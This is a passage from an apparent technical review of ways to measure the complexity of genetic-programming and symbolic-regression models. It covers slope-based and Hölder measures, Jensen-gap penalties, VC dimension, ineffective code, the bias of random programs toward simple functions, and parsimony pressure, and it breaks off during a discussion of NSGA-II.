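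For a model with one input, the program sorts the data by that input, joins neighbouring outputs with straight lines and calculates their slopes s1, s2, s3 and so on. The score is the sum of the changes between consecutive slopes:

|s1 − s2| + |s2 − s3| + |s3 − s4| + …

Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A model with outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 has slopes of 1, 1 and 1, so it scores 0. A zigzag with outputs 0, 2, 0 and 2 has slopes of 2, −2 and 2. The slope changes by 4 each time, so the score is 8. The curve x² has slopes of 1, 3 and 5, so it scores 4.

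The score depends on the units. Recording the outputs in metres instead of kilometres multiplies the score by 1,000, so scores are comparable only between models of the same dataset.

*Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (Magessi, 2024) uses a version that divides the sum by the number of data points minus two, so a larger dataset doesn't raise the score by itself. The zigzag's score falls from 8 to 4. Where several records share an input value, the paper replaces their outputs with the median.

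### More than one input

With several inputs, the program repeats the calculation for each input and adds up the results. This can make a perfectly flat surface look jagged. Take the model x1 + 2·x2, whose response surface is a plane, and these four records:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |

When the records are sorted by x1, the slopes are 3, −1 and 3, so the plane scores 8, the same as the zigzag. Sorting by x2 adds nothing, because x2 has only two different values. The slope jumps because x2 also changes from record to record, while the program calculates each slope as if x1 were the only input.

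When two records have nearly equal values of one input, a difference in another input can make the slope between them very steep. If two records have x1 values of 1 and 1.001, and their outputs differ by 0.5 because of x2, the slope along x1 is 500. This may be one reason Magessi's scores are often so large that she plots them on a logarithmic scale.

Magessi's version also skips inputs that the formula doesn't use, so a formula with fewer inputs tends to score lower. Magessi sees this as a benefit, because it encourages evolution to drop irrelevant inputs. But the score then mixes smoothness with the number of inputs. In one pair of runs, the two best models oscillated about equally in each input, but one used four inputs and the other all seven. Skipping unused inputs also brings back some dependence on how the formula is written, since adding x2 − x2 to a formula without x2 can raise its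 score.

Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, call the measure "mathematically questionable" for a related reason. The measure combines separate estimates along each input, and nobody has shown how far the result is from the Hessian, the full table of a function's second derivatives. The Hessian also records how the slope along one input changes as another input changes. The surface x1·x2, for example, is straight along either input when the other is fixed, but its slope along x1 changes with x2.

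Haut, Huang and Alessio (2025), in *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models*, calculate the rank of the Hessian, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the surface bends, and average it over three points. The rank is 0 for any plane and 2 for x1·x2. After evolution has finished, they choose among models that already fit well by matching this average to an estimate of the input data's complexity. The rank doesn't reflect how strongly a surface bends, though. For sin(αx), it is 1 at almost every point, whether α is 1 or 1,000.

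### Comparing nearby records

Another way to handle many inputs is to compare only training points that are close in all of them. *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming* (Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues, 2011) does this with a measure called graph-based complexity. The measure links every pair of training points within a distance δ of each other, and the score rises the more often the model gives linked points very different outputs.

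The analyst has to choose δ. If δ is too small, hardly any records have neighbours, and if it is too large, the program compares records that have little in common. Choosing it must be especially difficult for data like Magessi's drug datasets, one of which has 626 inputs and only 131 records.

Trujillo, Silva and colleagues tried a measure based on Hölder regularity in *An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting* (2011). Hölder regularity describes how quickly a function's variation shrinks as one zooms in on a point. In *Evolving estimators of the pointwise Hölder exponent with Genetic Programming* (2012), Trujillo, Legrand and colleagues explain the idea for images. Each point has an exponent, which is near 0 where the function varies wildly and near 1 where it is smoother.

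To estimate the exponent, the program finds the gap between the function's highest and lowest values within some distance of the point, then repeats this for smaller distances. For √|x| around 0, the gap is 0.1 within a distance of 0.01, and 0.01 within 0.0001. The distance has shrunk by a factor of 100 but the gap by only a factor of 10, so the exponent is 0.5. For a sloping straight line, the gap would also shrink by a factor of 100, giving an exponent of 1.

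The exact exponent requires infinitely fine data, so in practice the program fits a line to the logarithms of the gaps and distances. According to the 2012 paper, such estimates tend to be slow and depend on the smallest and largest neighbourhoods the analyst chooses. Regression data are also usually scattered, whereas an image provides a regular grid of pixels. The function sin(1,000x) is smooth at a fine enough scale, so the exact exponent wouldn't pick it out as irregular, and only an estimate from coarser data could.

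### Do these scores track overfitting?

The early results were mixed. Vanneschi and colleagues called their findings on one artificial and two real problems encouraging, but Sambo and colleagues point out that in those experiments lower slope-based complexity did not necessarily mean less overfitting. Castelli and colleagues found that, on three real problems, graph-based complexity correlated better with performance on new data than an earlier measure did. Trujillo, Silva and colleagues then tested the slope-based and Hölder measures together and concluded that both were generally poor indicators of overfitting. The Hölder measure seemed potentially useful only in extreme cases.

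Magessi's results look much more favourable. She measured overfitting as test error minus training error and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this gap and slope-based complexity. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Inputs | Records | Correlation with overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 7 | 536 | 0.924 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 506 | 0.906 |
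| Plasma protein binding | 626 | 131 | 0.894 |
| Bioavailability | 241 | 359 | 0.866 |
| US crime | 13 | 47 | 0.843 |
| Lethal dose | 626 | 234 | 0.839 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 1,030 | 0.831 |
| Air pollution | 15 | 60 | 0.723 |

These correlations are strong, but they don't show that the score can identify the overfitted models in a population. Magessi pooled the best models from every generation of two methods, ordinary genetic programming and a version that selects for low slope-based complexity. In the ordinary runs, complexity mostly rose over the generations, so it would correlate with anything else that rose during a run. The models from the other method clustered at low complexity and low overfitting, which strengthens the correlation. Comparing models from the same generation of the same method would be a fairer test, and closer to the choice an analyst faces at the end of a run.

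The pooling may explain why Magessi's conclusion differs from the 2011 one. Her changes to the score may also explain it, because her version gives higher scores to models with more inputs, which have more opportunities to fit noise.

### Other scores from the training outputs

Tikhonov regularization is a general name for penalties that discourage extreme solutions, and papers on genetic programming use the term in more than one sense. Magessi describes versions that penalise a function's derivatives. Penalising second derivatives discourages wiggles. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that penalises the size of the outputs, ‖f(X)‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares), to prevent very large predictions on new data.

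Azad and Ryan used the variance of a model's outputs. Magessi objects that variance does not measure how the outputs change along the input axis, and Sambo and colleagues point out that a straight line can have a higher variance than a sine wave.

Vanneschi and Castelli (2021), in *Soft target and functional complexity reduction*, proposed a measure that uses the inputs as well as the outputs. The score is the correlation, across all pairs of records, between the distance separating their inputs and the distance separating the model's outputs. A simple model's outputs should differ more as its inputs get further apart, so here a higher score means a simpler model. Unlike graph-based complexity, the measure needs no threshold, and changing the units of the output doesn't affect it.

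The next table applies these scores to the one-input examples. Lower is simpler in every column except the last.

| Outputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Slope-based | Output size | Output variance | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (line) | 0 | 3.7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 (x²) | 4 | 9.9 | 12.25 | 0.81 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2 (zigzag) | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | −0.32 |

Output size and output variance rank the zigzag as the simplest of the three because neither depends on the order of the outputs. The distance correlation ranks them sensibly. It also works better with two inputs. The plane x1 + 2·x2 scores 0.71 on the four records above, much higher than the zigzag but still below 1.

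All the scores in the table have a more basic weakness when the choice is between models that fit equally well. Two models with the same input that fit the training data perfectly have identical outputs at every training point, so any score that depends only on those outputs is the same for both. Magessi motivates her method with a drawing of two curves that pass through the same noiseless points, one nearly straight and the other oscillating between them. Slope-based complexity calculated at those points is the same for both curves.

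### Testing the model between the data points

The remedy is to run the model on inputs outside the dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this, both based on the idea that a model should be accurate near the training examples as well as on them.

The first is to add a little random noise ε to each input and measure how much the output changes. The penalty, called a finite difference, is the sum of

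[f(x + ε) − f(x)]².

The justification is a short inequality. If y is the measured output at x, then

[y − f(x + ε)]² ≤ 2·[y − f(x)]² + 2·[f(x) − f(x + ε)]².

The left side is the error on the noisy copy of the example. It can be large only if the model is wrong on the original example or changes a lot nearby. But this assumes y is still correct after the input moves. That is reasonable when y is a category, such as "cat", but less so in regression, where the true output usually changes too. As a result, the finite difference penalises steepness. The line f(x) = 3x adds 2.25 to the penalty for every noise step of 0.5, even though it is straight.

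The second method measures how far a model departs from a straight line. It takes a weighted average of two inputs and compares the model's output there with the same weighted average of the two original outputs. The difference is called the Jensen gap. For f(x) = x², the inputs 0 and 2 average to 1, where the output is 1. The outputs at 0 and 2 are 0 and 4, which average to 2, so the gap is 1. A linear model always has a gap of 0, however steep the line is.

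Zhang and colleagues square the gap to get the penalty. They prove a similar inequality for it, which shows that the error at a blend is large only if the model is wrong at one of the two original points or departs from a straight line between them. For each training example, they make ten blends, with weights usually close to half and half, and keep the largest squared gap. The score is the average of these largest values across the training examples. They use the same blends for every candidate model, so no model gets a better score through a lucky draw.

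The method should blend only neighbouring examples, but Zhang and colleagues define neighbours by how similar their measured outputs are, not their inputs. If the true rule is y = x², the examples at x = −2 and x = 2 both have an output of 4, so the program is likely to pair them. An equal blend gives x = 0, where the correct model outputs 0 instead of 4, so the method penalises the correct formula.

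### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Statistical learning theory measures the complexity of a class of models by how much freedom a learner has when choosing from it. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes/no rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t", where t can be any number, can label a single point yes or no. With two points, no choice of t labels the left one yes and the right one no, so the VC dimension is 1. The family sin(αx), which can fit pure noise, has an infinite VC dimension.

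A single finished rule labels each point in only one way, so its VC dimension is 0 whether its boundary is straight or jagged.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The program labels each example +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, finds the model in the class that agrees best with the labels, and averages that model's agreement over many sets of tosses. Agreement is the average of label times output. With four examples, a class that can reproduce every pattern of labels scores 1. A class of two models, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, scores 0.375. A class with a single model scores 0, because on average the model agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees.

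VC dimension is defined for a class of formulas, so to score one evolved formula, researchers have to place it in a class or change the definition. Alonso, Montaña and Borges used a class in *Model Complexity Control in Straight Line Program Genetic Programming*. They evolved lists of instructions that can reuse earlier results, and assigned each program to the class of all programs with at most L operations other than addition and subtraction. They showed that, with the other settings fixed, the VC dimension of this class grows no faster than L⁴, but said that this bound may be far from the best possible. Two formulas with the same L get the same penalty, so in practice the score is a structural count.

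Alonso and colleagues compared the penalty with BIC and the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC) on 500 random polynomials, 100 for each number of inputs from one to five. With one input, the average squared error on new data was 0.24 for the penalty, 0.38 for BIC and 0.39 for AIC. With three inputs, it was 2.24 for the penalty, 2.89 for BIC and 2.62 for AIC. With five inputs, the penalty no longer had an advantage. Its error was 8.63, the same as BIC's, and AIC's was 8.51. They suggest that the harder problems may have needed longer runs.

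Qi Chen and colleagues' 2022 method, as Magessi describes it, maps a regression model's outputs to the range −1 to 1 and finds their highest correlation with sets of random labels. According to Sambo and colleagues, the method produced smaller models that generalised better than those from standard genetic programming, but it required lengthy tuning. Other work estimated the VC dimension from experiments on paired datasets, which took a lot of computation.

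### Evaluation time

The simplest proxy is the time a computer takes to run the model on the data. In *Time Control or Size Control?*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues use this time as their measure of complexity. Formulas take longer to run if they are larger or contain slow operations such as sines.

They checked this with random formulas of 10 to 300 nodes, running each one 50 times. Formulas with 75 nodes built from sines and cosines took about as long to run as formulas with 175 nodes built from additions and subtractions. A computer's other tasks also affect the timing, so they stopped background services, fixed the processor's speed, reserved processors for the experiment and gave it high priority. After that, one timing per model was reliable enough.

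They then adapted four existing methods for limiting size to limit time instead, and compared the two versions of each method on five problems. Limiting time produced significantly more accurate models in 17 of the 20 comparisons and less accurate ones in two, with no significant difference in the other.

The method works best when the formulas are similar in size, because time differences then reflect the operations they contain, so Sambo and colleagues also tried starting every run with formulas of exactly ten nodes. This improved test accuracy in 16 of the 20 cases when they limited time and in 11 when they limited size.

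Their 2021 paper replaces the explicit limit with a race. The computer evaluates many models at once, and each can join the breeding population as soon as its evaluation finishes, if it is accurate enough. Faster models can therefore reproduce earlier. On all six test problems, the race produced more accurate models than both standard genetic programming and a version with strong size control. Its models were simpler than the standard ones but not as simple as those from size control.

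These gains don't show that limiting running time prevents overfitting, because accuracy improved on the training data as well as on the test data. The search may have found better formulas. Running time is also a weak guide to smoothness. Like a node count, it hardly separates sin(2x) from sin(9x), which should take about the same time to run.

### Coverage, cost and jagged targets

Even the measures that use new inputs cover only part of the input space. The blends in the Jensen gap always lie between existing records. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because real records often occupy a small part of that space and there is little reason to require smoothness where no data will ever appear. But the score therefore doesn't measure how the model behaves just outside its training range, where many of Vladislavleva's models failed.

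Computing time limits how often a search can use some of these scores. The distance correlation compares every pair of records, about 530,000 pairs for the 1,030 records of concrete strength. The input distances need calculating only once, but the output distances change with every model. Using ten blends per example requires running each model on ten times as many inputs as the training set contains. Vanneschi and colleagues saved time in 2010 by scoring only the best model of each generation, which is enough for studying overfitting but not for selecting against complexity.

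Some targets are jagged, such as electricity demand, which rises and falls every day. A model that follows such a target correctly will score worse on most of these measures than one that smooths the peaks away. To deal with the Jensen gap, Zhang and colleagues train a separate model, a large set of randomised decision trees, and use it to predict the output at each blend. If the prediction is too far from the straight line, the program discards the blend and tries another. In the y = x² example, the trees would probably predict a value close to 0 at x = 0, so the program would discard that blend.

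This check depends on the trees' accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues switch it off when the trees predict held-out training data poorly. The trees may do poorly because the data are noisy, in which case a strong preference for smoothness is sensible. They may also do poorly because the target is too jagged for them to learn from the available records, and then nothing protects the correct model from the penalty.

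## When do size and behaviour disagree?

A node count and a smoothness score can rank two models in opposite orders. A tree may contain more nodes than its function needs, a single symbol or constant may make its behaviour much more complex, and the range of the data determines how much of a curve's shape the model uses.

### Large trees with simple behaviour

Ineffective code such as x − x adds nodes without changing the output. Terms that cancel are harder to spot. Take

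(x + 1)·(x + 1) − x·x − 2·x.

This tree has 15 nodes. Multiplying out the first product gives x² + 2·x + 1, and the other two terms cancel everything except the 1. The output is therefore 1 for every x, which a single leaf could produce. But deleting any one term changes the output. Without 2·x, for example, it becomes 2·x + 1.

A tree can also be large without any waste, simply because it uses many inputs. A weighted sum of ten inputs, a1·x1 + … + a10·x10, has 39 nodes but a flat response surface. If all ten inputs matter, the tree can't be made much smaller, because each input needs its own weight.

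### Extracting the effective part of a tree

Banzhaf and Bakurov measured how much of a typical evolved tree is ineffective. Their program replaces large subtrees with smaller ones whose training outputs match to five decimal places. It starts with the largest subtree that has a match, replaces it with the smallest match, and then skips everything inside the old subtree. It repeats this until no matches are left.

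The two subtrees in a pair can come from different branches. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's example, the program replaces x1 + x1 + x1 in one branch with 3·x1 from another. Starting with the largest subtree saves work. In the same example, a big subtree that always equals x0 contains the useless product 0·3·x1. The program replaces the whole subtree with x0, so it doesn't need to simplify the product.

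This procedure reduces the 15-node tree above to a single node, because the whole tree gives the same outputs as its own leaf 1. But it can use only subtrees that the tree already contains. The similar tree (x + 3)·(x + 3) − x·x − 6·x always equals 9, yet none of its smaller subtrees does, so all 15 nodes stay. The single leaf 9 computes the same function, but its phenotype, Banzhaf and Bakurov's term for the simplified tree, has one node instead of 15.

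The tests used five real datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 |
| Bioavailability of drugs | 358 | 241 |
| Heating of buildings | 768 | 8 |
| Concrete slump | 103 | 7 |
| Concrete strength | 1,005 | 8 |

Each run evolved 100 trees for 100 generations, with no limit on depth, so that bloat could develop. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's pooled results from all five datasets, the full trees were on average two to three times as long as the extracted ones, so between half and two-thirds of a typical tree had no effect on its training outputs. The extracted trees also grew during the runs, but much more slowly.

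An approximate version also merges subtrees whose outputs are only similar. For each tree, the program ranks the differences between all pairs of subtrees and treats the smallest 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20% as zero. For example, x0 + x3 may become x0 if x3 takes only small values. This made the trees 10 to 20 times shorter. The reduction of up to 20 times mentioned in the paper's conclusion must refer to this version, which changes the function.

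Approximation lowered the population's average error on both training and test data, but it made the best models worse. In one run on the slump data, the 2.5% setting gave the same tree as the exact method. Coarser settings reduced the model to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov admit is of little use.

### Small trees with complex behaviour

Zhang and colleagues use x1·x2 and sin(sin(x)), which have three nodes each, to show that expressions of the same size can behave differently. For x between 0 and 20, sin(sin(x)) goes through about three full waves, while x1·x2 doesn't oscillate. Their expressional complexity scores are also close, at 5 and 6.

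The four-node formula sin(αx) is a more extreme case. Suppose there are three records, at x = 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the model answers yes when sin(αx) is positive and no when it is negative. Eight values of α then give these answers:

| α | x = 1/2 | x = 1/4 | x = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | yes | yes | yes |
| 3π | no | yes | yes |
| 5π | yes | no | yes |
| 7π | no | no | yes |
| 9π | yes | yes | no |
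| 11π | no | yes | no |
| 13π | yes | no | no |
| 15π | no | no | no |

These are all the possible patterns, so one of these values fits the data perfectly even if the labels are random. With a fourth record at x = 1/16, there are 16 patterns, and the odd multiples of π up to 31π produce them all.

The constant 11 is 1011 in binary. Without the final 1, its digits from right to left are 1, 0 and 1, which stand for the labels no, yes and no. The constant stores the labels much as a lookup table would, but as a single leaf it adds only one to the node count.

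This works only for suitable points. If the records are at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of α gives the answers yes, yes, no, yes. Ignoring multiples of 2π, the first two answers require α to be between 0 and π/2, and the third narrows this to between π/3 and π/2. Throughout that range sin(4α) is negative, so the fourth answer is no.

Division can hide extreme behaviour between the data points. Suppose the measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3. The seven-node formula

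x + 0.001/(x − 1.5)

is never off by more than 0.002 at these points. But it has a pole at 1.5, where it divides by zero. Its output is −8.5 at x = 1.4999 and 11.5 at x = 1.5001.

Behavioural measures score this formula very differently. Its slope-based complexity at the four data points is about 0.01, almost the same as the straight line's score of 0. Its order of nonlinearity is the maximum, 10,000, because the denominator's range, −1.5 to 1.5, includes zero.

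Vladislavleva warns that evolution can create such models even when the search controls size and discards every model with an infinite training error. In her view, checking models on extra data reduces the risk but does not remove it. She also mentions interval arithmetic, which works out the possible range of each operation from the ranges of its inputs. For x between 0 and 3, it shows that x − 1.5 can be zero and is therefore unsafe as a denominator. It can also reject safe expressions, because it treats each appearance of x as if it varied independently. For example, x·x − x + 1 is never below 0.75, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −2 to 10 and would reject it as a denominator.

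Vladislavleva's experiments suggest that small but highly nonlinear models are common. The next table shows how many of her final models had the maximum order of nonlinearity when the search selected for accuracy along with either small size (expressional complexity) or low order of nonlinearity.

| Problem | At the maximum: selected on size | At the maximum: selected on order |
|---|---|---|
| UBall5D | 92% | 4% |
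| Salustowicz | 86% | 31% |
| Salustowicz2D | 82% | 5% |
| SineCosine | 78% | 8% |
| RatPol2D | 42% | 2% |
| Kotanchek | 41% | 2% |
| Ripple | 30% | 2% |
| RatPol3D | 22% | 1% |
| Tower | 1% | 0% |

Among the size-selected Salustowicz models, the 14% below the maximum had an average order of only 12.2, so few models fell between the low orders and the maximum. In one Salustowicz2D run, 45 of the 50 final models were at the maximum, and four of the other five counted as linear. The score often overestimates a function's complexity, so some models at the maximum may not have had jagged outputs. But the two columns differ greatly, and the share of models at the maximum varies widely between problems. On the industrial Tower data, selecting on size produced almost no models at the maximum.

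### The same tree on different input ranges

The formula exp(x) has two nodes whatever range of x the data cover. For x between 0 and 0.1, its output rises from 1 to about 1.105, and a straight line joining the ends stays within about 0.0013 of the curve, just over 1% of the rise. For x between 0 and 10, the output rises from 1 to about 22,026, and such a line misses the curve by up to two-thirds of the rise. At a precision of 0.0001, the order of nonlinearity is 2 on the narrow range and 15 on the wide one.

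A change of units can change a formula's size without changing the curve it describes. Suppose the curve is exp(x), which has two nodes, and x runs from 0 to 10. If someone records x in units 100 times as large, the values run from 0 to 0.1 and the same curve becomes exp(100·x), which has four nodes. The effect of α in sin(αx) also depends on the range of x. Even with α = 1,000, the formula rises smoothly from 0 to 0.84 as x goes from 0 to 0.001.

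On a narrow training range, exp(x) and a straight line may appear equally smooth, so an analyst who compares them there may learn little about which is safer to use on a wider range.

### When size is a fair guide to behaviour

For some kinds of model, size limits how complicated the output can be. A decision tree with eight leaves can give at most eight different answers. If it has one numerical input, its output changes at most seven times as that input increases. But the leaf count doesn't limit how large those changes are, and a tree with many leaves may have a simple output because several leaves give the same answer.

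Polynomials have a similar limit. A tree built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication has one more leaf than it has operations, so a 15-node tree has eight leaves. Each leaf has degree 0 or 1, and only multiplication can raise the degree, by adding the degrees of the two expressions it multiplies. The degree of the whole tree therefore can't exceed the number of leaves. With one input variable, a 15-node tree has degree at most 8, and its curve has at most seven turning points. The true degree, found by multiplying out the brackets and combining like terms, may be much lower, as in the tree whose terms cancel to leave 1.

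The limit becomes much weaker if the program has a separate square operation, because squaring uses a result twice while the tree contains it only once. For example, each time we replace the x in x² − 2 with another copy of x² − 2, we add three nodes and double the degree. Ten nested copies take 31 nodes and have degree 1,024, and the curve turns 1,023 times between x = −2 and x = 2. Without the square operation, the curve of a 31-node tree can turn at most 15 times.

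A small tree is good evidence of simple behaviour if the search excludes sines, nested squares or exponentials, and denominators that can reach zero. The inputs and constants must also stay within a moderate range, because even a·x is very steep if a is large enough. A large tree is weaker evidence of complex behaviour. Before concluding that the behaviour is complex, an analyst should remove ineffective code, combine like terms and check that the tree isn't large simply because it uses many inputs.

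Under these conditions, Dabhi and Chaudhary's claim that structural and behavioural complexity are generally equivalent is a reasonable approximation. But many symbolic regression systems don't meet these conditions. Vladislavleva's system, for example, allowed division, squares and fractional powers on every problem, and sines and exponentials on some.

### Why evolution may find simple functions without being told to

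A random program is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) studies this in a system small enough to count every possible program. Each program is a list of six instructions instead of a tree, and it takes three yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no output. Each instruction applies one of four logical operations to two values, each read from one of five places, and saves the result in one of two places. That makes 4 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 200 possible instructions and 200⁶, or 64 trillion, possible programs. But three yes/no inputs have only eight combinations, so these programs can compute at most 2⁸ = 256 different functions, which the paper calls phenotypes.

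Hu and colleagues generated a billion random programs. If all the functions were equally common, each would have appeared about 3.9 million times. The function that always returns "no" appeared almost 109 million times, and 17 functions never appeared. The always-"no" function is so common partly because, in this design, the places that store results start out as "no".

They measured a function's complexity as the smallest number of effective instructions in any program they found for it, using another billion programs of 5 to 20 instructions. These are the counts for some of the functions:

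| Effective instructions needed | Times each function appeared in a billion programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 to 47 million |
| 2 | 1.3 to 7.1 million |
| 3 | about 46,000 |
| 4 | about 800 to 12,000 |
| 8 | 0 |

The reason is that simple functions leave more room for ineffective code. A function that needs two instructions leaves four free, and there are up to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways to fill them. A function that needs five leaves one free, with at most 200 ways to fill it. These are upper limits because some extra instructions would interfere with the working ones. *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions* (Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa, 2024) gives the same explanation for why the number of programs falls exponentially as functions become more complex.

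Langdon (2002), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, concluded from a mathematical model that most programs without recursion compute constants, and most of the rest compute other simple functions. Langdon also calculated how long programs must be before the mix of functions they compute stabilises. Beyond that length, making random programs longer hardly changes the variety of their behaviour.

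This bias also affects searches. Hu and colleagues searched by changing one program step by step, accepting any mutation that did not increase the error. For one hard target, the searches usually arrived through two neighbouring functions that need only two instructions, and much less often through equally close neighbours that need four. Many searches for the harder targets failed within the 2,000 steps allowed, so the bias hinders search when the correct function is complex.

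Biology provides similar evidence. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the idea with monkeys typing at random. A monkey is very unlikely to type 01 five hundred times in a row, which takes 1,000 correct keystrokes. If a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, a 21-character command could produce the same output. The argument gives an upper limit on the probability of an output p:

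P(p) ≤ 2^(−a·K(p) − b),

where K(p) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit.

Johnston and colleagues tested this by simulating square tiles that stick together into flat shapes. An evolving string of bits determined which edges stuck together. All of the roughly 13 million shapes made of 16 tiles had the same, highest fitness, so selection could not favour one of them over another. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, just over one in a million, but these accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. A symmetric shape repeats the same parts, so it needs fewer instructions and leaves more of the bits free to vary. Random strings, with no evolution, produced the 16-tile shapes in similar proportions.

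The same pattern appears in natural molecules. Protein complexes with six parts are far more symmetric than arrangements chosen at random from all the possible ones. In a database of natural RNA, simple structures are the most common for molecules 30 units long. How often a structure appears in the database also correlates with how often random sequences produce it (correlation 0.71).

The yeast example is the closest to behavioural complexity. Researchers varied 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle and recorded when the concentration of one protein complex rose and fell. Simple patterns were much more common than complicated ones, and the natural yeast's pattern was the simplest they found.

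The formula sets an upper limit on how common an output can be, and that limit is low for complex outputs. A simple output can still be rare, although Johnston and colleagues cite work showing that random sampling tends to give outputs close to the limit. They also expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs* reports the same bias in a simplified computer model of how bodies develop, but predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find.

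The effect is especially clear in Hu and colleagues' genetic programming experiment because program length is fixed. They expect a softer limit on length to have a similar but less visible effect. They also say their results may not apply to systems in which a program builds its solution gradually, the way an embryo develops.

"Simple" here also means easy to produce with the available instructions. The function that returns true when exactly two of its three inputs are true is easy to state in English, but the shortest program that Hu and colleagues found for it had eight effective instructions, and none of the billion six-instruction programs computed it. A bias towards short descriptions also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. In a system that permits sines and large constants, the rapidly oscillating function sin(1,000·x) takes only four nodes.

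Random programs may mostly compute simple functions, but selection can also overcome this bias. A search that rewards only low training error will keep a complex function whenever it fits better. In Magessi's ordinary runs, for example, slope-based complexity mostly rose from one generation to the next.

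## Does selecting for simplicity prevent overfitting?

Many systems use parsimony pressure, meaning any selection rule that favours smaller models, to counter the tendency towards complex models that fit the training data better. These rules usually produce smaller models, but the evidence that they also reduce error on new data is mixed.

### Limits and penalties

The oldest method is a fixed limit on tree size or depth. In Koza's version, as Dabhi and Chaudhary describe it, the program discards any child that exceeds the limit and keeps the better parent instead. A depth limit alone still allows very large trees. At the traditional limit of 17 levels, a binary tree can have up to 131,071 nodes. For a size limit, Riccardo Poli suggested estimating the smallest tree that could solve the problem and adding 50% to 200%, so an estimate of 20 nodes would give a limit of 30 to 60. This estimate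 is hard to make in symbolic regression, which people often use because they don't know what the answer looks like.

A penalty works more gradually. The search selects on

f − c·s,

where f is the model's accuracy, s is its number of nodes and c is the price of a node. Suppose f is the training R² and the population contains a 1-node, a 5-node and a 25-node model:

| c | 1 node, R² = 0.30 | 5 nodes, R² = 0.80 | 25 nodes, R² = 0.92 | Best score |
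|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.795 | 0.895 | 25 nodes |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 5 nodes |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −4.08 | 1 node |

The largest model gains 0.12 in R² for 20 extra nodes, so it scores best only if c is below 0.006. If c is above 0.125, the single-node model scores best, although it explains less than a third of the variation. Choosing c means deciding in advance how much accuracy each extra node must add. Ni and Rockett (2015), in *Training Genetic Programming Classifiers by Vicinal-Risk Minimization*, note that people usually set such weights by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

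The right complexity penalty also depends on the dataset. In *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (de França, 2023), a penalty of c = 0.01 on R² reduced overfitting, but only on small datasets. We would expect this from description length, because a much smaller gain in accuracy is enough to justify an extra node when there are more data.

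Poli and Nicholas McPhee proposed an adaptive penalty in 2008 that recalculates c in every generation:

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size).

This is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against size. For four trees with 3, 5, 7 and 9 nodes and fitness values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the covariance is 0.55 and the variance of the sizes is 5, so c is 0.11. The penalised scores are −0.13, −0.05, −0.17 and −0.09, which have no correlation with size. If trees reproduce in proportion to these scores, selection doesn't favour large trees overall. Crossover alone doesn't change the average size either, so the average should stay roughly constant.

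Keeping the size constant does not necessarily prevent overfitting. In 2011 Kronberger, Kommenda and Affenzeller compared runs with no penalty, with the adaptive penalty, and with the adaptive penalty applied only after detecting overfitting. According to de França, they found no significant difference.

### Selecting without a price per node

Some methods favour smaller trees without setting a penalty for size. Lexicographic parsimony pressure, for example, picks the smaller of two trees only when their fitness is exactly equal. This has little effect when fitness is continuous, because exact ties are rare.

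Sean Luke and Liviu Panait proposed the double tournament, which holds separate contests for fitness and size. For example, the program might draw two groups of trees at random and take the fittest from each. The smaller of these two winners then becomes the parent with a probability of, say, 70%. Only the order of the trees matters in each contest, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how much accuracy an extra node is worth. The analyst still has to choose the probability, which controls how strongly the search favours small trees.

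Pareto selection treats accuracy and size as separate objectives. The most popular algorithm is NSGA-II, which appeared in about 70% of the recent papers surveyed in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Virgolin and colleagues, 2022). In each generation, it pools the parents and children and finds the models that no other model dominates, which form the first front. It sets these aside and repeats this with the remaining models until every model belongs to a front. It then fills the new population one front at a time, starting with the best. If a front is too big for the remaining places, it gives priority to models in the less crowded parts of that front.

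### How tiny models can take over

NSGA-II has a weakness when model size is an objective. Identical copies of a model never dominate each other, because none is better on any objective. The best one-node model is often the input that best predicts the output. The search finds it almost at once, and every copy of it belongs to the first front.

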